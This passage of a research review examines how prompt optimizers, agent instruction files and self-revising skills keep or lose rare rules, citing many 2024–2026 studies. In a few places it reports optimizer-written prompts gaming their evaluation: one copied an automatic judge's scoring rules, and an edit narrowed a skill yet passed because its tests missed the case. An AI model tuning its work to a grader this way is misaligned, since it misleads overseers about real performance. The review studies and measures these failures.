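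Older optimizers differ just as widely in how they change prompt length. Using a Llama model and five benchmarks, Zehle and colleagues found that EvoPrompt, which breeds new prompts from old ones, made prompts about 9 percent shorter on average. OPRO, which shows a model earlier prompts with their scores, made them 44 percent longer, and PromptWizard made them 23 times as long. Some prompts in the early literature are also short because researchers limited their length. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023), for instance, capped prompts at 50 or 200 tokens to match previous work. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which existing optimizers made prompts up to 14.7 times as long.

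A prompt can grow and still lose a rule, of course, so someone has to look for the rules themselves.

### Rules that the score never tests

Han and Kim preregistered their study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before the main runs. Their starting prompt for answering questions stated each requirement in one sentence. The model had to reply with only a JSON object (a standard data format), keep the answer to 20 words, and write "UNANSWERABLE" if the text did not contain the answer. For HotpotQA, it also had to cite its sources. Han and Kim then ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, which revises prompts using a language model's written criticism. All three optimized only for the share of correct answers.

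The rule about unanswerable questions is the most informative example for rare content. Every training and validation question had an answer, so none of them needed the rule and the gate did not protect it.

The rule about unanswerable questions nearly always survived anyway. Across 18 runs on two sets of questions, Han and Kim checked 63 combinations of run and requirement, and in 61 of them the final prompt still contained the requirement's key phrase. Even if both missing phrases came from the rule about unanswerable questions, 16 of the 18 final prompts kept it. The check would not detect weakened wording, but the result is still evidence against the idea that unused rules disappear quickly.

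However, the runs were short. Each explored between one and ten distinct prompts, starting from a few plain sentences that a model could easily copy. If a typical final prompt was three rewrites away from the original, keeping 61 of 63 phrases would mean losing about 1 percent per rewrite. At that rate, a rule would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting through a hundred rewrites. The result is consistent with a model that tends to preserve content when rewriting, but also with a gradual loss that would be hard to detect over ten prompts or fewer.

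The results for function were different. The table shows results on HotpotQA, where Han and Kim made some test questions unanswerable by removing the relevant paragraphs. They first limited each reply to 200 tokens during both optimization and testing, then retested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Measure on HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
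| Correct answers, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Unanswerable questions handled correctly, 200 tokens | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Unanswerable questions handled correctly, 1,024 tokens | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

Under the tight limit on reply length, the optimized prompts gave far more correct answers but lost much of the ability to decline. They still told the model to write only a JSON object, but they led it to reason at length first, and the limit cut off many replies before the object appeared. The gate accepted these prompts because the reasoning raised the score by more than the truncated replies lowered it. A comparison of the old and new prompts would have found the JSON-only rule in both. When longer replies were allowed, nearly all of the lost ability to decline returned.

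On SQuAD 2.0, the other set of questions, replies fitted within the limit and optimization made the model slightly better at declining to answer. So a rule that the score doesn't measure may lose its effect, keep it or work better, depending on what else the optimizer changes.

Han and Kim also tried two stricter gates. The first rejected any prompt that broke some requirement more often than the starting prompt did. On HotpotQA, all nine runs with this gate returned the starting prompt, which lost the entire gain in accuracy. The gate was so strict that in three of those runs the starting prompt itself failed it on a second evaluation. The second gate counted any violation as a wrong answer during the search. It made valid JSON much more common with GEPA and TextGrad, but accuracy fell by 6 points with GEPA and 14 with TextGrad.

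Each requirement in this study applied either to every question or, in the case of abstention, to none of the questions used for optimization. The study therefore cannot show how the frequency with which a rule is needed affects whether it is kept. A direct test would start with a prompt containing equally long and unusual rules, needed in perhaps 50, 10 and 1 percent of tasks, and count how many remain after a hundred rounds. Han and Kim came close to such a test but did not run it, and GEPA's own evaluation started from simple prompts with almost no specialized content to lose.

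### A symptom in six notes out of 200

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) varied the frequency of the cases an optimizer had to find, not of the rules it had to keep. They used 400 hospital notes, half for developing prompts and half for validation. The task was to tell whether a note recorded shortness of breath (23 percent of notes), chest pain (12 percent) or the "brain fog" of Long COVID (3 percent). Each starting prompt was just the name of the symptom.

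In each of seven iterations, the system measured its sensitivity (the share of real cases it found) and its specificity (the share of other notes it correctly excluded). A language model then explained the errors on whichever measure was below target and rewrote the prompt. A simple gate returned the system to the previous prompt if the new one did worse on the development notes, and the system then tried again.

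The table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flagged notes that are real cases, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns come from a separate trial with a "guiding agent", which interrupted the process whenever results stopped improving and told the system to try a different direction.

| Symptom | First iteration | Seventh iteration | Guided, development notes | Guided, validation notes |
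|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1 and 0. The prompt became too strict after a revision meant to stop false alarms, and too loose after one meant to recover the missed cases. At the third and sixth iterations the system found no cases, yet its accuracy was 95 to 97 percent. Answering "no" for every note would have been 97 percent accurate, so a gate based on accuracy would have accepted a prompt that never found the symptom.

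The guiding agent made the result for brain fog worse. It produced the best score on the development notes but zero on the validation notes, apparently because the system had fitted the prompt to a few particular patients. A "selector agent", which chose the iteration with the best development score after all seven had finished, avoided the zero score. But it chose the first iteration for all three symptoms, so the six later iterations contributed nothing to the final results.

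These swings come from very few patients. Cagan and colleagues compared their system with a list of expert-chosen terms, which flagged every note for brain fog and had an F1 score of 0.058. Flagging all 200 notes gives that score when six are real cases, so each patient accounts for 17 percentage points of sensitivity. The selected prompt scored 0.25, and the best prompt, from the second iteration, scored 0.44. Finding one patient with one false alarm gives 0.25, and finding two with one false alarm gives 0.44, so the difference could be a single patient.

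Three symptoms from one hospital are too few to establish the paper's conclusion that instability is worse for rarer symptoms. Brain fog had the largest fall, but the most common symptom also fell much further than chest pain. The study used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, and a current model would probably recognize descriptions of brain fog more reliably. Most importantly, a prompt that consists of a symptom's name has no specialized content to lose. The study is evidence that six cases are too few for deciding whether to keep a revised prompt. Similar swings might well have erased a doctor's rule about brain fog if the prompt had included one, but the study didn't test this.

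### What the score rewards

Optimizers often fail to improve scores even on common tasks. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers three times each on four tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Each optimizer tried about 100 prompts with 20 training questions and was then tested on 100 new questions. Of the 72 runs, 49 percent scored below the unoptimized prompt.

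HelpSteer2 was a clear exception. In this task, the model grades answers against a rubric and has to report its grades in JSON. The plain prompt scored 68.0, and all six methods improved on it, with averages between 69.3 and 74.8. The model could already produce the required format but did not use it by default, so a single instruction helped on every question. If all 18 runs on this task improved, about 65 percent of the runs on the other three tasks did worse than the plain prompt. Most of those losses were around a point or less, which is hard to distinguish from no change with only 100 questions.

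A noisy gate can detect the benefit of a format instruction because the instruction helps in every task. The same paper found that most other wording matters little. In a separate experiment with two-step systems, the researchers tried all 100 combinations of ten prompts for each step on 30 questions. Differences between the questions accounted for 19 to 91 percent of the variation in scores, while the choice of prompt for either step accounted for less than 1 percent. To detect the benefit of a rule that matters in one question out of a hundred, a gate would have to distinguish it from that variation.

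They suggest a small test before optimizing: write 10 to 20 prompts, try them on 20 questions, and continue only if the best beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. This test separated their one success from their three failures. On tasks that an agent either passes or fails, though, one question out of 20 is worth 5 points, so the best of ten prompts could easily pass the test by luck. Whether optimizing helps also depends on the model. With Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods helped on HelpSteer2.

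Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion with newer models. They distinguish three reasons for failure: the model lacks knowledge, runs out of room to answer, or misunderstands the required format. Optimization helped only with the third. On a set of very hard science questions, GEPA learned specialized rules, including conventions for writing molecules as text, but these did not improve results on new questions, possibly because rules learned from a few failures did not cover them.

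On one task, a financial analysis by GPT-6, GEPA raised the score from 0.70 to 0.84. Part of the new prompt reproduced the automatic judge's scoring rules, which the rewriter had inferred from feedback on failed answers. When Yang and Li deleted that part, the score fell to 0.81. About 0.03 of the 0.14 gain therefore came from highly specific content that passed the gate but was useful only for scoring well with this judge. The exact split is uncertain because the validation set had just eight examples and the final test 20, but deleting a passage and retesting is the right way to measure its contribution.

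Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied almost 20,000 individual revisions from the logs of three optimization frameworks. In the main analysis, GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant information. Gong and Wen then compared the change in accuracy between revisions that increased a feature and revisions that did not, adjusting for the state of the earlier prompt.

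Of 60 combinations of feature and task type, 11 were significant when tested individually, compared with about three expected by chance. Only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests, both in tasks that require following a sequence of steps. In these tasks, revisions that added irrelevant information did 6 points worse than other revisions, and revisions that told the model to monitor its own reasoning did 6 points better. On commonsense questions, adding irrelevant information seemed to help.

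A month-end workaround is irrelevant to most tasks. If the first association is causal, the burden c of carrying such text could be far larger for some kinds of work than for others, and there would be good reason for a gate to drop it where the burden is large. But the evidence is observational. Optimizers change several things at once, and they may add clutter mainly to prompts that already perform poorly.

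The choice of tests also affects which abilities a gate protects. *APEX* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how recent prompts did on them. It labels a task easy if every recent prompt solved it, hard if none did, and mixed otherwise. Its optimizer learns and tests mostly on mixed tasks, where prompts are most likely to give different results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on IFBench, this raised accuracy from 38.5 to 52.3 percent. Drawing tasks at random gave 42.9 percent, and drawing only hard ones gave 30.3 percent, worse than the starting prompt. This suggests that optimizing only on the hardest tasks can make a prompt worse at ordinary ones.

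This way of choosing tests could leave a rare rule unprotected when the rule works. If recent prompts have all passed the month-end export thanks to the workaround, the export counts as easy. Wang, Si and colleagues reserve part of each test, initially up to a fifth, for catching regressions, but they fill it first with mixed tasks that the current prompt passes. A revision that drops the workaround might therefore go through several tests before the export comes up again.

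An optimizer can also base its final choice on something other than the average score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, let an agent run the whole search, keep a file of lessons, and choose or write the final prompt after reading the full record of results. This method beat GEPA by 1 to 2 points on three benchmarks and by 11 points, 53.3 to 42.2 percent, on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks. They report that the agent's choice sometimes scored higher on the test than the prompt with the highest validation score, but they do not separate this effect from the rest of the design. An agent that reads the record could notice that only one prompt handled a month-end export and copy the workaround into the final version. It could also mistake the workaround for clutter, because the decision still depends on a model's judgment of what matters.

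## What happens to instruction files in real code repositories

In public code repositories, most instruction files with a long history of edits are longer than when they started. If revision steadily removed specialized content, these files should be short and generic.

The most detailed evidence comes from Chakrabarti, who followed individual instructions through the edit histories of CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and similar files in 1,867 GitHub repositories. An instruction is a single command, usually a clause or a sentence. Software compared each version of a file with the next and matched instructions whose wording was identical or close enough, which produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes. In a hand check of 50 pairs of versions, the software made no false matches but missed about 7 percent of the true ones, so some rewordings count as a deletion and an addition.

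The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226 percent over its history. A minority of files with very large increases raised that average, and the median file gained only about 19 percent. Among repositories with more than one recorded version, 64 percent gained instructions and 27 percent lost them. At the end of the recorded history, the median file had 39 instructions, and one file in ten had at least 131.

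In other field studies, people also added more than they removed. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 files and labeled 100 later commits (saved changes) by hand. Of these, 66 added instructions and at most 19 deleted any. Chakrabarti took the list of repositories from this study, so the two results are not fully independent. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, counted 4,297 added headings and 1,099 deleted ones in 448 files from a different sample of repositories. Additions exceeded deletions in all 16 categories of content. Prompts embedded in application code follow the same pattern. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, classified 1,463 changes to such prompts, of which 30 percent added something and 9 percent removed something.

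Instruction files do not always grow, though. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports no clear pattern in when or how often AGENTS.md files changed, and most of the changes it describes adjusted existing instructions.

### Why old instructions tend to stay

Chakrabarti traces this to maintainers losing track of why each instruction is there. A maintainer who has just watched an agent fail can add a line in a minute and knows why it is there. Anyone who considers deleting it a year later needs to know whether the failure would return. Testing the file without that line may not show this, because two lines can prevent the same failure, which then returns only if both are removed. Testing every combination of 39 instructions would take about 550 billion tests. A maintainer could test a few likely combinations instead, but even that is far more work than adding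 a line.

The model built on this idea concerns the deletion hazard, h(a). This is the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction at age a, counted in commits to the file, given that it has lasted that long:

h(a) = x × e^(−ka).

Here e^(−ka) is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason for the instruction, and x is the chance that the instruction then turns out to be unnecessary. The fitted values are x = 0.072 and k = 0.222, so the chance of recovering the reason halves every 3.1 commits. The hazard is 5.8 percent at the first commit after an instruction appears and 0.8 percent at the tenth.

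An instruction's chance of lasting forever is the product of 1 − h(a) over all ages. The hazard shrinks by a constant factor with each commit, so its sum is finite and the product stays above zero. With the fitted values, the product is 74.5 percent. If each commit adds one instruction, the file should contain about 745 instructions after 1,000 commits and keep growing at the same rate. If the hazard were a constant 3 percent, every instruction would eventually disappear, after about 33 commits on average, and the file would level off at around 33 instructions.

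The hazard of deletion falls as instructions age, whereas it should rise if maintainers mainly deleted outdated ones. It still falls after adjusting for file size, so maintainers having less time for each line as a file grows does not seem to explain the decline. People were 1.33 times as likely to delete their own instructions as other people's, which makes sense if they are more likely to remember why they added them.

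Another explanation is harder to rule out. Some instructions may be bad, and if maintainers remove those early, the remaining ones will be deleted less often as they age, even if nobody forgets anything. Chakrabarti's model of this process fitted very badly with one estimation method, but with another it explained 54 percent of the variation in deletion rates by age, compared with 66 percent for the forgetting model. The forgetting model fits better, but not by enough to settle the question.

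Either way, this is strong evidence against the simplest kind of decay, in which every line faces the same risk at every revision. Under the fitted model, an instruction that has survived ten commits has only about a 3 percent chance of ever being singled out for deletion. The model does not include how often tasks need an instruction, so a month-end workaround that survived its first few weeks would be nearly as safe as the testing rule.

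### Most instructions that disappear go in mass deletions

The hazard model covers only the instructions that people deleted a few at a time. Of the 125,270 instructions lost, 84,233 (67.2 percent) disappeared in commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. Chakrabarti calls these commits rewrites and excludes them from the model, reasoning that nobody judges instructions one by one during a rewrite. With rewrites included, just over half of all the instructions in the study had disappeared by the end of their file's history.

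The prediction of endless growth therefore applies to a file that nobody rewrites. If a file gained five instructions per commit but lost three-quarters of its content every twentieth commit, it would never have more than about 133 instructions.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues concluded that instruction files change through small additions, not through large deletions or rewrites. The median commit in their study deleted fewer than 15 words. Chakrabarti found only 1,077 rewrites, but the median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. These findings can both be true because rare, large rewrites have little effect on the size of the median commit.

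In 52 files with enough history before and after a rewrite, the median instruction count fell by 73 percent and was still 61 percent below its old level ten commits later. After the rewrite, the files grew faster in percentage terms, but they gained fewer instructions per commit because they were so much smaller.

The study doesn't show whether these rewrites spare rare rules, because it did not record how often tasks needed each instruction. If each rewrite kept instructions at random, the workaround would have at most a one-in-four chance of surviving one rewrite and at most a one-in-sixteen chance of surviving two. Its chances would be lower if the person or agent rewriting the file kept only what seemed central, as the models summarizing conversations did. But a maintainer who deleted whatever the model already knows would keep the workaround and drop the testing rule.

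After a rewrite deletes rules, the commonly needed ones probably return sooner. In 60 percent of cases where an addition restated an instruction the file had once contained, the earlier copy had disappeared in a rewrite. Chakrabarti suspects that wrongly deleted rules come back because the agent starts failing without them. If so, a rule needed every day could return within a day, while the workaround would be missing until the next month-end failure, when somebody would have to work out the fix again.

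Rewrites may also lose less content than they appear to. About 31 percent left the file empty, possibly because the team abandoned it or moved its contents. Chakrabarti searched for deleted text in a repository's other instruction files and found some in only 3.3 percent of rewrites, but the study did not cover skills, where a careful maintainer might well put specialized rules. The edit histories are public, so a researcher could trace these moves, estimate from later commits how often each deleted rule would have applied, and compare how often rare and common rules survive.

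### Recording why a rule exists

If maintainers keep unnecessary instructions because they have forgotten the reasons for them, writing the reasons down should help, but few do. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census of popular repositories, Zarzycki (2026) found that 74 percent of directives gave no reason and that only 10.8 percent of repositories cited an incident or other evidence anywhere. Chakrabarti found a phrase such as "because" or "so that" in 0.9 percent of instructions. The results probably differ so much because Zarzycki had a language model judge whether a directive gave a reason, while Chakrabarti searched for particular words.

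Chakrabarti then tested the effect of recorded reasons in an experiment based on IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check. It worked like this:

1. The experimenter hid a task's two or three requirements, such as "exactly four paragraphs" or "no commas", and kept only a general description of the task.
2. In each round, one model did the task using the current prompt.
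3. A program checked two of the hidden requirements and returned vague complaints, such as that the number of paragraphs was wrong.
4. A second model, the maintainer, read the prompt and the complaints and could add or delete instructions. It started afresh every round, with no memory of earlier ones.

Some maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would disprove that guess, and which guesses had already failed. Later maintainers read these comments, but software removed them before the first model saw the prompt. The table shows the results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks. Excess size is the number of instructions beyond those in the original task.

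| Comments the maintainer could read | Instructions | Excess size | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed list | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Reasons recorded by earlier maintainers | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Recorded reasons nearly eliminated the excess without lowering performance. But neither group of maintainers had learned the task well. Both closed only about a third of the gap between an empty prompt, which met 22.2 percent of the requirements, and the original instructions, which met 85.6 percent. Prompts averaging 2.2 instructions were the right length but often had the wrong content.

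A shorter run with 64 tasks shows that prompt length is a poor measure of success. Maintainers who read comments written for unrelated tasks produced prompts as short as the originals, but scored 5.1 points lower on requirements met than maintainers who read comments written for their own tasks. The irrelevant comments apparently led them to delete useful instructions.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare rules. Each round checked two of at most three requirements, so each requirement came up at least two-thirds of the time on average, and Chakrabarti lists rarely triggered instructions among the cases the experiment does not cover. Still, recording the reason for a rule could help protect a rare rule as well as help remove a useless one. For example, if the workaround's comment reads "Export failed on March 31; editing the dates hid the error and sent wrong invoices," a rewriter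 who sees it is less likely to mistake the line for generic advice and can check whether the export still uses the same code.

### When deleting text is the right decision

In the ETH Zurich evaluation, *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, instruction files brought no significant gain in task success. Follow-up experiments suggest that redundancy was the reason. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories, files written by language models did raise success, by an average of 2.7 points. Most of the content in these files apparently repeated what the agent could already read elsewhere.

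The researchers also removed one kind of content at a time from those files and reran the tasks with GPT-5.2. Removing the testing instructions cut cost by 21 percent on one set of tasks and 16 percent on the other, with no significant change in success on either. It seems right to delete instructions like these that an agent can work out for itself.

That conclusion does not extend to the workaround, because a rule needed in one task out of a hundred would matter in only one or two of the evaluation's own 138 tasks. Despite the null result, agents did not ignore these files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, so an instruction can change behavior a great deal without changing the success rate.

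*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* gives an example of local knowledge that was useful without affecting correctness. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it always loaded, and it finished about 23 percent sooner with the file. The comparison covers only five tasks, and the other agent in the study, Codex, showed no such saving. Still, a gate that counted only passed tests would not have measured this benefit, and so would have given no reason to keep the warning.

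Chakrabarti also tested whether pruning helps in real repositories, using instruction files that the maintainers of 11 projects had rewritten. Models attempted 37 later coding tasks with four versions of each file, and two other models judged how many of the applicable instructions they had followed.

| Version of the file | Average instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
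| After the real rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without recorded reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons reconstructed from the history | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Deleting text worked better when the reasons for it were visible, and the shortest file was no better than one almost four times as long. The other results are harder to interpret. Chakrabarti kept only tasks on which the old file had led to at least one followed instruction, which favors the old file. More importantly for rare rules, the judges scored only the instructions that the real rewrite had kept, so if it had deleted a month-end workaround, the test would not have counted the loss.

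Pressure to prune instruction files is common, and some of it falls on specialized content. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) collected advice on writing these files and looked for violations in 100 popular projects. In 35 of them, they found a supposed fault called "Skill Leakage", which means that a file that loads every time contains specific, rarely used instructions. The recommended fix is to move such instructions into skills or other documents that load on demand. This keeps the text, but one of the guides they reviewed warns that Claude often ignores a document if the main file gives only its path, so the main file also has to explain when and why to read it. In another case, a team cut its file from 598 lines to 149 because it believed that current models work best with 150 to 200.

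vLLM, with its limit of 200 lines for the main file and 300 for each specialized guide, has unusually careful rules for staying within them. Contributors should split or prune a file that is too long and not compress the wording, which would rule out shortening the workaround to "Check time-zone settings when date tests fail". They should also try a prompt without a proposed rule and leave the rule out if the agent behaves correctly. That is a sensible test for "Run the test suite before every commit". For the workaround it would work only if the contributor tried it on a month-end export, because on any other task the agent would seem not to need the rule.

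### How far this applies to agents that revise themselves

People still do much of this maintenance. Zarzycki found a coding agent's signature on 24.5 percent of the commits that touched instruction files. The true share of commits involving agents is higher because many tools leave no signature, but nobody knows by how much. A person may remember why an instruction was added, while an agent that starts each session without memories has only the text. If instructions survive because the reasons for them have been forgotten, agents would be expected to keep even more of them than people do.

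In Chakrabarti's experiment, prompts grew as models maintained them, and they grew more with stronger models. After 15 rounds without comments, prompts maintained by Claude Haiku 4.5 were 1.7 times the size of the original instructions, and those maintained by Claude Opus 5 were 6.7 times. The models could make only itemized updates, which may explain why these prompts grew instead of collapsing as prompts did under wholesale rewriting. The form of the update may therefore matter more than which model makes it.

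Most of these files are also never scored. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun the versions of prompts from before and after documented changes in 101 projects, but only seven projects had usable test cases or example inputs. The field data therefore show what happens when selection depends mainly on a developer noticing that something went wrong, but not which content a score-based gate would keep.

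These histories track text, but a rule can stop working even while its text remains. Tafreshipour and colleagues describe a prompt that required chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and later gained the instruction "Keep it short!" Conflicts also arise between files. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction files in the same repository, and in 16 percent of pairs, the guidance would lead an agent to act differently depending on which file it read. In Dawarich, a location-tracking app, AGENTS.md specifies one tool for checking JavaScript formatting and CLAUDE.md requires another, yet a count of surviving instructions would include both. None of these studies tested whether an agent with a file of 131 instructions still follows the one that applies on the last day of the month.

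## Trials of ways to keep specialized content

Several methods can help specialized content survive: itemizing updates, retaining records, storing constraints apart from a summary, recording reasons, and basing the final choice on the full record of results. Two more direct methods are checking that the agent can still do what it used to do before accepting a revision, and preventing the rewriter from changing some of the text.

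### Penalizing departures from what worked

Yu and colleagues trace capability erosion to updates that serve only the current tasks. Their remedy, capability-preserving evolution, adds a penalty for moving away from whatever supported earlier work. If R is the thing the agent revises, the new version should minimize

L(R) + λ × Ω(R, R_old),

where L is the average error on current tasks, Ω measures the departure from the old version, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a smooth error function, they prove an upper limit on forgetting that is proportional to 1/λ². The update itself shrinks roughly as 1/λ when λ is large, so doubling λ cuts the limit on forgetting to a quarter but also halves the step toward the new tasks. The proof doesn't carry over to text, which has no smooth error function, so each experiment substitutes something practical for Ω.

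In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues built a workflow, which is a sequence of steps and prompts, on simple tasks in simulated customer service. They then let a model revise it for up to three rounds, using only the workflow's failures on complex tasks. The model revised freely in one branch, while in the other it also received a list of objectives, output requirements and habits for avoiding failure, taken from the original workflow. The table shows success rates with GPT-5.1 as the optimizer.

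| Tasks | Free revision | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, airline | 57.1% | 64.3% |
| Simple, retail | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Simple, telecom | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Simple, average | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Complex, airline | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Complex, retail | 20.3% | 45.3% |
| Complex, telecom | 14.0% | 17.5% |
| Complex, average | 23.9% | 33.4% |

The penalty raised successes on simple tasks from 27 to 35, but there were only 68 such tasks, so the gain could be due to chance. Almost all the gain on complex tasks came from retail. With GPT-5 nano, the averages also rose, from 46.8 to 55.7 percent on simple tasks and from 22.8 to 26.7 percent on complex ones.

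The freely revised workflows grew much longer but did worse. After each failure, the model tended to add another validation step. Each addition was reasonable, but together they made the workflow reject valid actions that looked slightly unusual and end conversations that could still have succeeded.

The effects were smaller in other trials. When Yu and colleagues trained small models on three medical subjects in turn, penalizing changes to the weights that had mattered for earlier subjects raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 points. They also tested memories containing notes on three areas of mathematics. After updates on geometry, average accuracy in the old areas fell from 83.9 to 81.6 percent without protection and to 83.3 percent with it. With protection, about 20 more answers out of 1,200 were correct.

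### Deleting the least-used skills

In the same study, an agent solving math problems had a library of at most 30 skills. When new skills exceeded the limit, the system deleted those the agent had used least often, which selects directly against rare content.

This policy, like a count of helpful marks, doesn't account for how much a skill helps each time. The system would delete the month-end workaround before a tip that applies in one task out of 20, even if the workaround adds 50 points to the success rate on its tasks and the tip adds only two. In that case, the workaround raises the overall success rate five times as much as the tip does.

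The agent studied algebra, then geometry, then number theory. In the protected version, the system merged similar skills to make room and did not delete skills with a good record. This raised final accuracy by 0.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the subject and model. The gains were largest in number theory, which no later subject could displace, so better retention can't explain all of the gains. A model can also re-derive much of this mathematics without notes.

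Even the protected version might not preserve the workaround, because a skill that was always rare has a shorter record of success than one used heavily last year. The protected memory has the same weakness, since it shields entries that have succeeded repeatedly and leaves those with little evidence open to change. Both designs are therefore better suited to knowledge that was once common than to knowledge that was always rare.

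### Tests made from a skill's own history

Programmers keep tests of old behavior and run them again after every change. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, apply this practice to skills:

1. The system stores up to 64 past runs for each skill, sampled at random from the runs that used it.
2. A language model turns them into eight tests. Some check the answer, some check the steps taken, and some check that a past mistake does not recur.
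3. When the rewriter proposes an edit, the system runs the tests. It accepts the edit if all of them pass and rejects it if more than half are critical tests that failed.
4. In other cases, the rewriter gets up to three attempts to repair the edit, and the system runs the same tests each time.

Before deleting a skill, the system must pass that skill's tests using only the remaining skills. This helps separate unneeded text from text the agent depends on. The system rejected 20 percent of proposed deletions outright and sent another 14 percent for repair.

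Across three benchmarks and four ways of proposing edits, the tests raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered accuracy on new ones by 0.8 to 1.5 points. They also increased running time by 11 to 16 percent. The table compares methods on one benchmark and uses "erosion" to mean the fall in accuracy on old tasks.

| Method | Erosion (points) | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
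| No protection | 18.7 | 62.4% |
| Rehearsing old tasks | 13.1 | 58.5% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.3 | 11.2 | 56.6% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.7 | 7.9 | 49.1% |
| Stored tests | 7.3 | 60.9% |

In Yi and colleagues' test, the penalty slowed learning considerably, whereas in Yu and colleagues' own workflow trial it accompanied better results on new tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain because the benchmarks differ and Yi and colleagues were comparing a competitor's method with their own. A plausible explanation for the slower learning is that a penalty discourages large changes whether or not they do damage, while a test can let a large harmless change through.

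When a model wrote new tests after seeing the proposed edit, 24 percent of the repaired versions that passed made old tasks worse, compared with 9 percent when the tests stayed fixed during repair. Leaving out tests against past mistakes increased erosion from 7.3 to 11.4 points. The workaround's ban on editing the expected dates would need a test of this kind.

### When the case has not come back

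If tests are perfectly reliable, an accepted edit cannot lower performance on the tasks they cover, so the average loss in success rate cannot exceed the share of old tasks without a test. In practice the tests were imperfect. They covered 86 percent of old tasks, and after a typical accepted edit, performance fell on 4 percent of those and on 18 percent of uncovered tasks. Uncovered tasks made up 14 percent of the total but 42 percent of the tasks on which performance fell.

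The tests are likely to miss rare cases. Suppose month-end exports account for 1 percent of the runs of a general billing skill. There is a 53 percent chance that none of the skill's 64 stored runs includes one, and even a stored export may not be chosen as one of the eight tests. Yi and colleagues describe an edit that narrowed a skill to a single customer's ID and passed because none of the eight tests involved another customer. The system caught the edit when it used 12 tests. Skills with short histories also eroded more than those with full histories, by 9.8 points against 6.9, though they differed in other ways too.

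If the workaround had its own skill, every stored run would be relevant, but there would be hardly any runs. The system writes a new skill's first tests at the next scheduled refresh, from runs that used the skill. If no export has failed since somebody added the skill, the system has no runs to write tests from. Later refreshes can also drop tests. By the end of the experiment, 78 percent of the behaviors protected at the start still had a test, or 91 percent if the system carried critical tests forward.

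The person or agent who discovers the workaround is therefore best placed to write its test, because at that point they have both the export that failed and the fix that worked. They could save the input, set a simulated clock to the last day of the month, and check that the export succeeds with the expected dates unchanged. A model could write a test later from the rule's wording alone, but if the wording is wrong, the test will probably be wrong too. Yi and colleagues tested neither approach for rules that had never come up again.

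One trial applied a change-review system to the history of a public skill repository. Of 204 changes that people had merged, 23 later needed a fix because they had broken something that used to work. The system would have rejected seven of the 23, accepted four after repair, and let 12, more than half, through unchanged. The changes it rejected were about six times as likely to need a later fix as those it accepted at once.

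### Checking a skill's limits

A skill can also fail because an agent applies it in the wrong situation. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a statement of its purpose, which revisions must copy unchanged, and criteria for when the skill applies and what following it should look like. Software can check these criteria against the record of a run. They may be too loose if a run meets them but fails, and too strict if a run violates them but succeeds. For example, a skill meant to prevent pointless repetition counted two identical actions in a row as a loop. A successful run contained such a pair, so the rewriter raised the threshold to three.

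The system replays stored runs before accepting a revision. The new criteria must agree with the outcomes of those runs at least as often as the old ones and must not reject a larger share of successful runs. They must also do no worse on balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight.

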